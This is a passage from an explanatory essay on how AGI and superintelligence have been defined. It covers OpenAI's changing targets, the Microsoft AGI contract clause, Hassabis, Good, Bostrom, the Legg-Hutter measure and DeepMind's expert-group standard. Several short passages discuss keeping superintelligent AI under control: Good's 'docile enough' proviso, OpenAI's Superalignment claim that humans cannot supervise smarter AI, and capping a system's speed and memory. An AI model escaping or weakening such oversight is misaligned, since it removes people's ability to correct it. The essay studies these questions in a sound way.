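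By that autumn, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had a different target of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They said they would define what that meant instead of trying to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. The Decoder objected that this lets Altman choose the goal and then announce that OpenAI has met it. That is a fair worry about any target a company sets for itself, but a research job is at least easier to inspect than most of the economy, because outsiders could ask which experiments ran without human help and whether the results held up.

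*Our principles* (Altman, April 2026) mentions AGI twice without defining it, once when restating the mission and once in the phrase "other AGI efforts". Its stated goal is for as many people as possible to have "truly general AI". Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other developers on safety problems before going further. The principles do not repeat the Charter's promise to stop competing with a project that is close to AGI.

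*Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), a plan published that June, has three goals: an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth, and "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. It does not say what a personal AGI must be able to do. If the Charter's meaning still applied, everyone would own a system that outperformed humans at most paid work, and few people would probably earn much by doing that work themselves. Altman and Pachocki seem to mean something else. They want AI to help people pursue their own goals, and they write that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want".

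A personal AGI therefore sounds like a very capable assistant. Assistants can improve gradually and reach more people each year, without AGI arriving on a particular day. Yet the same plan mentions a "post-AGI world", which implies a distinct period after AGI arrives.

OpenAI also scaled back its target for an automated researcher. The 2025 target was full autonomy by March 2028. In the June plan, OpenAI believes that by then AI systems "in tandem with our own researchers" may be doing a significant fraction of its research. A company could meet the newer target even if people still chose every research question.

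### The contract with Microsoft

While OpenAI was loosening its public use of the term, its contract with Microsoft still needed a definition that could settle each company's rights to the technology. Willison (2026) traces the arrangement to July 2019 in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. That month, Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI" technology. Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. The 2019 contract used the Charter's definition with small changes, so those rights depended on the meaning of the phrase "most economically valuable work".

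The partnership also barred Microsoft from pursuing its own AGI research and limited how much computation it could use to train a model, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025) in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*.

In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement had added a financial test. According to the report, as quoted by Willison, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit test as an addition to the comparison with human workers. If so, the popular summary that AGI meant $100 billion in profit is incomplete, because the system also had to outperform people.

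The figure came from OpenAI's structure, which capped its early investors' returns. Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI had technology that could earn enough to pay those investors everything they were owed. This made some sense as a contract term, because it protected Microsoft from an early declaration of AGI.

Profit is a poor measure of intelligence because it depends on the market as well as the machine. Suppose an AI system can do work for which employers now pay $1 trillion a year, at a computing cost of $100 billion. If OpenAI is the only seller and charges half the old wages, it makes $400 billion a year and earns the required $100 billion in three months. If several rivals offer equally good systems, competition pushes the price towards the computing cost and the profit towards zero. The machine is the same in both cases, but in the second most of the benefit goes to customers,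 which the test doesn't measure.

A narrow system can also be extremely profitable. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mainly from advertising, and nobody considers ad-selection software to be AGI. A test based on total profit also needs a time limit, because a business that makes $5 billion a year would reach $100 billion in twenty years even if its technology never improved.

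Profit is easier to measure than general intelligence. But the reported test concerned the ability to generate profits rather than profits already earned, so the companies might still have had to argue over a forecast. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. The test also fits awkwardly with OpenAI's warning to investors, in a 2018 term sheet quoted by The Verge, that it might be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

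Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new agreement on October 28, 2025. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners (Microsoft, 2025). If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI had declared AGI, limits on computing power would apply, though these were far above what the leading models at the time had used.

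If the panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, so OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to resist. Using outside experts was a sensible way to deal with that conflict, but, as The Decoder complained, the companies did not say who the experts would be or what criteria they would use. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had already dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

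The panel process lasted six months. When OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon in February 2026, Microsoft (2026) said that the October terms still applied. Willison quotes the joint statement, in which OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged. The two companies replaced the October terms on April 27.

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 announcement |
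|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Sale of access to OpenAI's models through other cloud providers | Restricted until AGI, with some exceptions | Allowed for all products |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
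| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

OpenAI (2026) says its revenue-share payments to Microsoft remain at the same percentage and are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Business Chief reports that the payments are capped at US$38bn (*OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn*). Willison concluded from OpenAI's wording that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder also reported that it had gone. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later confirmed this at a September press briefing, where he said that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

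The change removed OpenAI's most pressing reason to define AGI exactly. A fixed date and a cap on payments are much easier to administer than a panel's judgement about the whole economy. The Charter's promise to help a rival still depends on the definition, but OpenAI decides when that promise applies.

### Hassabis and the whole range of human thought

Google DeepMind's leaders usually define AGI in terms of the human mind rather than the labour market. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive and a co-founder of DeepMind, describes AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities that humans have. He reasons that the human mind is the only known example of general intelligence, so a machine that lacks some of its abilities may not be general.

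Hassabis emphasizes consistency and invention. The models of 2025 could win medals at mathematics olympiads but still made mistakes on school problems, which he took as a sign that something was missing. In a conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman that July, he suggested testing a candidate on tens of thousands of tasks that people can do, then giving a few hundred leading experts a month or two to look for an obvious flaw. To test invention, he proposed giving the system only what physicists knew around 1900 and seeing whether it arrives at relativity, or asking it to invent a game as deep as Go.

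The search for flaws is the more practical of these ideas. Morris and colleagues similarly argue that testers can rule out an AGI more easily than confirm one. The relativity test would require training data with no trace of later physics. A single failure would also prove little, because Einstein needed about ten years to get from special to general relativity, and a capable system might make some other discovery first.

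"All the cognitive abilities humans have" is also ambiguous, because it could mean the abilities people typically have or everything that any human mind has achieved. Almost no human could have discovered relativity, so the first standard wouldn't require invention at Einstein's level. The second would, but no single person meets it. Shane Legg, Hassabis's colleague and co-founder, has separated these standards. He calls a system that can do the cognitive things people typically do "minimal AGI", and reserves "full AGI" for one that covers the whole range of human thought, including its most exceptional achievements. Hassabis's AGI is close to the full version.

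A hypothetical system trained on detailed records of every large occupation keeps accounts, drafts contracts and answers customers, and uses robots to drive trucks and pack boxes. It needs little supervision and does the work better than the people who did it before. However, when a new tax law comes in, it keeps applying the old one until its developers retrain it, and it has never produced an idea that was not in the records. This system could meet the definition in OpenAI's Charter, because a large share of paid work is routine, but it would plainly fail Hassabis's. In Chollet's terms, its developers bought its skill with practice data. If most jobs involve more improvisation than their descriptions suggest, the system would fail the Charter's definition as well. Economists could measure how much improvisation ordinary work requires.

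The opposite case is a system that reasons, learns and invents as well as the best human minds, with no obvious gaps, but costs $5,000 an hour to run and stops for approval before every action. It would meet Hassabis's definition, which has no condition on price or independence. It would not meet the Charter's requirement of high autonomy, and hardly any employer would use it for accounting.

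## Superintelligence in research, from I. J. Good to Google DeepMind

A system that only equalled the best human minds could meet Hassabis's definition of AGI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that would far surpass them. Good had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* (2014) that Good may have been the first to set out the essentials of the idea.

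### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) interprets this strictly, requiring the machine's intelligence to far surpass every human's in every intellectual domain. Read this way, the definition is impossible to meet. For example, no machine can far surpass a careful ten-year-old at noughts and crosses, because two players who make no mistakes always draw. Later definitions usually avoid this problem by requiring superiority in "virtually all" fields.

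Good used the definition to argue that an ultraintelligent machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could design better ones still, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

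Good's definition does not quite support his argument, because it compares the machine with individual people, and people design complicated machines in teams. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, put the number of engineers needed to produce a new computer chip at about 400. A machine could be a far better engineer than any one of them and still design a worse chip than all 400 together. The definition also requires more than the argument needs, since a machine that excelled only at designing machines could start the intelligence explosion.

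In *Technological Singularity*, the writer Vernor Vinge quotes Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century, which Good called "more probable than not". Good also wrote that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of such a machine, according to organism.earth's collection of quotations from the paper.

### Bostrom's definition and three forms

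In 1998 Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do much worse than one person in many fields, even though they can do things no individual can. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

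Later writers usually cite the definition in Bostrom's 2014 book. As *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes it, a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This version omits the earlier phrase "best human brains", so on a literal reading the comparison could be with typical people, though Bostrom probably did not mean to lower the standard that far. Neither version requires a superintelligence to be conscious or to be a computer.

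Bostrom then distinguished three forms that a superintelligence could take.

| Form | Definition | Ways to improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Can do everything a human intellect can do, "but much faster" | Faster hardware |
| Collective | Many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" | More members, or better organisation |
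| Quality | At least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter" | Better ways of thinking |

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, compares the forms to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better cakes. The guide also illustrates how the usefulness of each form depends on the task. A person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one, because they would mostly look in the same places. A group does best when its members can work on separate parts of the task.

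The collective form is a change from 1998. Its definition compares a group with existing cognitive systems, which presumably include today's companies and research communities, so these don't qualify. A much larger or better organised group could qualify, even if all its members were human.

People disagree about how much a group gains from extra members. One commenter on the reading-group guide estimated that important advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, and blamed poor organisation, saying that scientists cannot absorb most of what other scientists produce. Another replied that earlier scientists had already made the easiest discoveries. A physicist in the same discussion described how experiments on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, became much harder within a few years of the first ones. These are informal estimates and anecdotes,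 but the disagreement matters for superintelligence. A million AI copies that share everything they learn could avoid the problem if it lies in organisation, but they will face the same difficulty as human scientists if the remaining discoveries are just harder.

Bostrom expected the three forms to differ in what he called direct reach, the tasks each can do by itself. He thought their indirect reach was the same, because a superintelligence of one form could eventually build the others. For example, a sufficiently fast mind could spend centuries of its own time working out how to design a smarter one.

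*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) takes this further and concludes that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing, since any AGI could achieve all three forms. That confuses what a system can do now with what it could become. A human-level program on a single computer might become a collective superintelligence if someone gave it a million more computers, but it isn't one before then. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* relies on this distinction when it proposes limiting a system's memory and processing speed to keep an AGI at or below the level of an average person. The paper warns that a system no faster than a human could still be qualitatively superintelligent.

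### Is a very fast human mind superintelligent?

The opposite case is a mind that is faster than a human's but no better. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a working software copy of a human brain, run on very fast hardware. In a passage reproduced in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), he writes that an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and that at a million times human speed it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic is about right, since a five-hour afternoon at 10,000 times human speed gives 50,000 hours of thought, or nearly six years without sleep.

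Suppose the emulation is of a typical adult and runs 10,000 times faster than a brain. It can do a year of thinking in about 53 minutes. If it receives a contract to check by the next morning, it can spend the night on ten years of legal study first. If it remembered what it had studied, it would probably check the contract better than most lawyers could by the same deadline.

Extra thinking time would not help with every problem. A week gives the sped-up brain emulation almost two hundred years to think, but if a typical adult could not discover relativity in two hundred years of trying, the emulation will not discover it in a week. Bostrom (1998) remarked in a mailing-list reply that no amount of speeding up would make a dog's brain equivalent to a human one. He called a sped-up human brain "weak" superintelligence and reserved "strong" for a mind that is also qualitatively superior. Good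 had made a similar distinction in 1965 between machines' speed and accuracy in routine calculation and people's imagination.

Bostrom doubted that the line between weak and strong superintelligence was sharp. If a superintelligence is a computer program, people could in principle carry out its steps by hand, without understanding them, and get the same results. But this would be impractically slow. One of his 1998 estimates of the human brain's processing power was about 10^14 operations a second. A person doing one operation a second would need about three million years to reproduce one second of thought by a program running at that speed. Bostrom accepted that calling such a program qualitatively superior may be "the least misleading way" to describe it.

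The fast mind therefore meets the 2014 definition only if performance is measured within a time limit. The emulation greatly exceeds people at most desk work in a given time, but the best result it could ever produce is no better than that of the person it copies. Bostrom must have meant performance within a time limit, since he counts speed as a form of superintelligence.

Even when there is a deadline, thinking faster helps little with work that is mostly waiting. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years no matter who runs it, and to an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a human brain, those years would feel like 50,000.

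### The Legg-Hutter measure

Good and Bostrom both define superintelligence by comparison with people, so their definitions cannot rank two machines that are both far ahead of everyone. IQ scores have the same limitation because they place a person within a human population. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes a measure meant to work for any agent, based on its definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

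In their framework, an agent takes actions, and an environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one. If they are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Almost any game, test or job fits this description, including running a shop.

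An agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

The terms mean the following:

- π is the agent, which can be a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons.
- μ is one environment, including the rules by which it gives rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
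- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight in the score.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A long random string has no pattern, so the shortest program that prints it is usually about as long as the string itself.

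E contains infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, halving it for each extra bit of complexity. They justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth number is 58. Intelligence tests treat 10 as the right answer because the rule behind it is simpler, and the weights give higher scores to agents that make the same kind of guess.

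A simplified version with three environments shows how the sum works. Their complexities are 1, 2 and 3 bits, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist gets the maximum reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the others, while a generalist gets 0.6 in all three.

| Complexity (K) | Weight | Specialist: reward × weight | Generalist: reward × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 |
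| 2 | 0.25 | 0 × 0.25 = 0 | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0 × 0.125 = 0 | 0.6 × 0.125 = 0.075 |
| Total | | 0.5 | 0.525 |

The generalist wins narrowly. The specialist comes close only because it excels in the environment with the most weight. If it had mastered the third environment instead, it would have scored 0.125. Real specialists usually do much worse. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, with a very basic learning program. The program keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation, takes that action 90 per cent of the time, and acts at random otherwise. It would be hopeless at chess, but it scores higher than Deep Blue because it picks up simple patterns in a great many environments. Legg and Hutter regard this as the right result because they are trying to measure general intelligence.

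Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method for calculating K. Finding the shortest program that describes an environment would require running every shorter program to see what it produces. Some programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. If a tester has found a 50-bit description, K is at most 50, but a 40-bit program that is still running might produce the same environment. More computing can improve an estimate, but the tester generally can't tell how close it is to the true value. Legg and Veness proposed a way to approximate the score in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) because turning the definition into a practical test was not straightforward.

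The score also depends on the programming language used to measure complexity, since the same environment can take more bits to describe in one language than in another. Suppose a second language describes the simplest toy environment just as briefly but needs one more bit for each of the other two. Their weights fall to 1/8 and 1/16. The specialist still scores 0.5, but the generalist drops to 0.6 × 0.6875 = 0.4125, so the specialist now ranks above the generalist.

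Legg and Hutter argue that the choice of language makes little difference. Any general-purpose language can run an interpreter for any other, so changing the language adds at most the interpreter's length to K, and they expect that length to be small for any reasonable language. But K is an exponent in the formula for an environment's weight, so a difference of only 20 bits changes the weight by a factor of about a million. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, accept that the choice may matter in practice.

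The more basic objection is to weighting environments by simplicity at all. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights give very little credit for the tasks people care about. If the shortest description of a shop, with its customers and suppliers, took 1,000 bits, running it perfectly would add less than 10^−300 to an agent's score. Almost all of the score comes from environments far simpler than any job. An agent that learns quickly in simple environments may well do so in complicated ones, but the score does not guarantee it.

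People may also score poorly on the measure. Legg and Hutter note that much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory information, and they wonder whether some learning programs would score higher than a person. *Human ≠ AGI* argues that, averaged over all possible problems, AI already outperformed any individual human in 2020. That claim does not imply that the AI of 2020 was superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, which covers only domains "of interest". Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds the full set of tasks too broad could restrict it to tasks of present or future human interest.

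The measure has an advantage over every definition based on human performance because it has a maximum. AIXI, a hypothetical agent that Hutter had described earlier, achieves this maximum. It starts by treating every computable environment as one it might be in, with simpler environments more probable. After each observation, it discards environments that fit badly or lowers their probability. It then considers every possible sequence of future actions and takes the next action with the highest expected long-term reward. It explores when the information is likely to increase later rewards and stops when it has learned enough. No computer can run AIXI, because AIXI would have to know K.

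Genewein and colleagues call this limit universal AI and place superintelligence somewhere between it and human level. Even universal AI would not win everywhere, since it could lose to a program built for chess until it had learned the game. AIXI also cannot reason about itself or another agent like it, because no computer can run AIXI and so it isn't part of any environment it considers. A 2025 extension of the theory addresses this. The researchers compare the theory to thermodynamics, which limits what any engine can do but doesn't show how to build one.

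### Tens of thousands of experts

Genewein and colleagues use the Legg-Hutter measure only as a guide when they define AGI and superintelligence in *From AGI to ASI* (revised November 2026). They draw on its ideas that intelligence varies continuously and that breadth matters, but they do not calculate scores with it.

They define AGI as AI with roughly the ability of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with the "Competent" level of Morris and colleagues, although that level is harder to reach because it compares AI with people who have the relevant skill. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things, since current models already are. An ASI must outperform large groups of experts at virtually all tasks of human interest. AlphaFold and the Go program AlphaGo do not qualify because each is superhuman in only one field. A system at expert level across a broad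 range of tasks would fall between the two definitions, and the researchers say it would arguably also be a form of superintelligence.

They require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and knowledge available in 2010. That group is about the size of a large corporation or an entire specialised research field.

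Over ten years, 20,000 experts would put in 200,000 person-years of work, or 5,000 forty-year careers, and 90,000 experts would put in 900,000. The definition sets no deadline for the AI. To match the smaller group in the same ten years, it would have to do about 55 person-years of work a day. To do so in one year, it would have to do about 550 a day.

The emulation at 10,000 times human speed would fall short, because even a copy of an expert would do only 100,000 person-years of work in ten years, half of what the smaller group does. At a million times human speed, it would pass the larger group's total within a year. It could still do worse on some problems, because 90,000 experts know more between them and try more approaches than one person working for a very long time. The speed comparison also assumes that human effort is fully productive, but people in real organisations spend much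 of their time in meetings or repeating one another's work. The researchers remove some of that waste by assuming good coordination.

Person-years are a poor unit for measuring work that can't be divided among people. For example, 20,000 people can't play a game of chess 20,000 times as well as one person. For such tasks, Genewein and colleagues let the human side use whatever arrangement works best, even a single gifted individual. The best chess player in the world would be a formidable opponent with ten years to think about each game.

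The researchers also allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances. Suppose a developer runs 200,000 copies of an expert-level model at human speed for a year. If the work divides perfectly, they match 20,000 experts working for ten years. If each stage has to wait for the one before, the copies fall far behind, because they have only one year to work through the stages and the human experts have ten. To outperform the experts at virtually all tasks within the year, the copies would also have to think faster or better than people do. The example assumes expert-level copies, but an AGI in the researchers' sense is only at median level, and a very large crowd of median adults will not necessarily produce expert work.

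A stricter version of the contest could also require the AI to be ten times faster, but that would not suit some kinds of research. A study of how a treatment affects patients after eight years takes eight years to run. The human group could finish it within its ten years, but an AI could finish it in one only if it could simulate human bodies accurately enough to replace the patients. Unless "virtually all" tasks excluded long experiments, a system could fail the test for reasons other than a lack of intelligence.

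### Why the experts stay in 2010

Without the restriction to 2010 technology, human performance would keep rising as tools improved. Education and textbooks would raise it too, because each generation starts from what the last one worked out. AI is itself one of the tools, so improvements in AI would also improve the performance of the humans it is compared with. Genewein and colleagues judge ten years with 2010 technology too short for the human team to build a superintelligence of its own.

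A fixed date keeps the standard constant, but the result becomes less informative as time passes. A drug company in 2026 has AI models that the hypothetical experts of 2010 lack, so it might outperform them on the same problem. An AI system could then pass the test and still do worse than a real company. The definition shows how far AI has moved beyond a past standard, but not whether people with modern tools can keep up.

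A definition could instead set the threshold at the point where people, even using AI, can no longer improve on what AI does alone. Many people would find that more meaningful than a comparison with the experts of 2010, because it directly concerns whether anyone still needs their work. But the threshold would depend on how well people and machines cooperate. A mediocre system might cross it just because a bad interface made it work worse with a human partner than alone. A brilliant system might never cross it, because an architect who knew what the client really wanted could still improve its designs.

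The comparison with 2010 experts cannot be run, because it would require assembling 20,000 specialists, depriving them of sixteen years of technology and waiting a decade for the result, for virtually every task. The standard helps researchers agree on roughly what they are discussing, but a court or regulator could not use it to decide whether a particular system was superintelligent. The researchers themselves describe measuring progress beyond human level with a practical benchmark as an unsolved problem.

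### Advantages and limits

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop improving near human level, especially when groups of AI systems are considered. Their reasons largely match Bostrom's three forms. Faster computers can make a program think faster. A developer can copy a program with everything it has learned, so after training one specialist, the developer can run as many copies as the available computers allow. Copies can also share what they experience far more completely than people can by talking. Each of these advantages grows as computing improves, and human brains do not gain in the same way.

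They also discuss a counterargument from the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who has suggested that people form deep, compact ideas about the world partly because they communicate so slowly. Someone who can convey only a few words a second has to work out what matters, while a machine that can transmit its raw data has less need to summarise and might not learn to do it as well. Models trained on human writing seem to pick up human abstractions, but the researchers are unsure whether that is enough to overcome the problem.

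The researchers also say that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. Its signals could not travel faster than light, and its computers would need energy. It would have to wait for the results of experiments it could not simulate, and building anything would take time and materials. Its measurements would have limited precision, so it could not predict the weather indefinitely far ahead. It could not find a general method for solving some mathematical problems, such as determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running, because no such method exists.

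These limits rule out fewer achievements than they might seem to. Many results in computer science concern the hardest possible version of a problem, while the versions that arise in practice are often much easier. A delivery company, for example, needs a good route for today's parcels, not the shortest route for every possible set of addresses. Nothing on the researchers' list forbids a superintelligence from "curing" ageing, simulating a whole human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate, but these might still prove too slow or too expensive for any system to achieve.

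## How OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and others define superintelligence

Google DeepMind's researchers compare a superintelligence with tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. Rival companies usually describe superintelligence in a sentence or two, in blog posts, open letters and interviews. When Meta reorganised its AI work around superintelligence in mid-2025, Fortune (2025) pointed out that the term had no agreed formal definition.

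### OpenAI from 2023 to early 2026

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which Altman wrote with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, describes superintelligence as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI". The description therefore depends on the Charter's ambiguous definition of AGI. If AGI only matches the median adult, an expert-level system might count as superintelligence, but if AGI already outperforms people at most paid work, it is hard to picture something dramatically more capable.

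The three men also forecast, more concretely, that within ten years AI systems might "exceed expert skill level in most domains" and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. The first condition concerns the quality of work and the second the quantity, and a system could meet only one of them. A million copies of a competent call-centre agent could handle a huge workload without being expert at anything, while one copy of a brilliant engineer might produce no more than a small office. A year later OpenAI put the ability to do the work of an entire organisation at the top of its scale of progress towards AGI, so it has described superintelligence and AGI in much the same way.

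Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wanted an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. They did not say where the threshold should be. The Decoder, in *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*, noted that they had not defined superintelligence either.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling superintelligent AI. In a footnote to *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company says it chose the word "superintelligence" over "AGI" to stress "a much higher capability level". It also writes in the main text that people will not be able to supervise AI systems much smarter than they are. This idea is more practical because researchers could test for it by planting errors in an AI's work and counting how many the reviewers catch. But defining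 superintelligence as AI that people cannot supervise would include some unimpressive systems, such as a program that writes more ordinary code than anyone can properly check, say a million lines a day.

In *Reflections*, published in January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". He did not define that sense, but he predicted that superintelligent tools could speed up science far beyond what people can do on their own. A month earlier, in remarks quoted by TIME, he had described "a long continuation" from AGI to superintelligence. If the two lie on a continuous scale, somebody has to choose the point where superintelligence begins.

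Altman proposed several such points over the following year. In an August interview, transcribed in The Singju Post's *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5… And What's Next* (2025), he imagined a system that did better AI research than OpenAI's whole research team and ran the company better than he could. Fortune (2025) reported that in September he told the German newspaper Die Welt that "scientific discoveries that humans cannot make on their own" would start to feel like superintelligence. That standard is low if "on their own" means without instruments, because nobody could have found the moons of Jupiter without a telescope. If it means without AI, one discovery in one field might be enough, and AlphaFold would arguably meet the standard.

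In December Altman offered a "candidate definition" on the Big Technology podcast (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win*). According to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*, he said a superintelligence would be better than any person, even one with "the assistance of AI", at being President of the United States, chief executive of a major company or head of a very large laboratory. The US Constitution would bar a machine from the presidency, so he presumably meant that the system could do the work, whether or not it was allowed to.

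Two months later, at a summit in New Delhi, Altman made the comparison without mentioning AI assistance for the human. Angelo (2026), in *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI*, quotes him as saying that superintelligence would outdo any executive "at some point on its development curve". DQ India's *By 2028, Intelligence May Shift to Data Centres* adds that he expected it to do better research than the best scientists. The phrase "development curve" implies that a system would already be a superintelligence before it outdid executives, which makes outdoing them a later milestone, whereas in December it was the definition.

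Altman also said in New Delhi that by the end of 2028 more of the world's "intellectual capacity" could be inside data centres than outside them. Because this claim is about total capacity, it could come true with systems no better than an average graduate if companies ran enough copies.

### Competing against people who have AI

OpenAI's policy paper of April 6, 2026, defines superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI" (quoted in Smith, *OpenAI Publishes 'Intelligence Age' Policy Blueprint for Superintelligence Transition*). OpenAI thus restored the clause about humans being assisted by AI. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) is the paper's introductory page.

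*Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) omits the last clause. It summarises superintelligence as the point at which AI can outperform the smartest humans, without mentioning assistance, which is a much lower standard.

| Date | Compared with | Tasks | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | AGI; in the forecast, experts and a very large corporation | "Most domains" | "Dramatically more capable" than AGI |
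| January 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| August 2025 | OpenAI's research team and its chief executive | AI research, running OpenAI | Better |
| September 2025 | Humans "on their own" | Scientific discovery | Beyond what they can do |
| December 2025 | Any person with AI assistance | Three leadership jobs | Better |
| February 2026 | Any executive, the best scientists | Running a company, research | Better |
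| April 2026 | The smartest humans with AI assistance | Not stated | Better |

Since 2023, OpenAI has changed its definition to compare AI with stronger human performance and has dropped the word "dramatically". The April definition doesn't say which tasks it covers, and "smartest" is an odd criterion for choosing the people to compare AI with. A brilliant mathematician using an AI model would still be a poor comparison for surgery, where AI should be compared with the best surgeon.

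AI assistance also creates a logical problem. If a person may use the system being tested, she can submit its answers unchanged and tie with it every time. The system can outperform people only if they make its work worse, by overruling correct answers, misunderstanding them or causing delays.

Adding a person often makes an AI system's results worse. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT combined the results of 106 experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together on tasks such as spotting deepfakes and diagnosing patients. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. Some of these systems therefore outperformed people who had their help, though none was close to superintelligent. To exclude them, OpenAI's definition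 would have to specify a wide range of tasks, which it does not.

Altman uses chess as a precedent, according to *Sam Altman Interview Analysis* (2025). IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but for some years afterwards a good player with a chess program could beat the program alone. Programs then improved until the human partner had little to add. Chess also shows a limit of the definition, because even a perfect system cannot outperform a well-assisted opponent when perfect play leads to a draw. In correspondence chess, where players may consult programs, nearly all games between leading players now end in draws.

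On tasks with room for improvement, an AI system can overtake people who use AI, even though better AI improves their performance too. In the hypothetical figures below, an engineer and an AI system look for 100 faults hidden in building plans.

| Year | Engineer alone | AI alone | Engineer with that year's AI | What the engineer adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 60 | 82 | +22 |
| 2 | 70 | 85 | 90 | +5 |
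| 3 | 70 | 96 | 94 | −2 |

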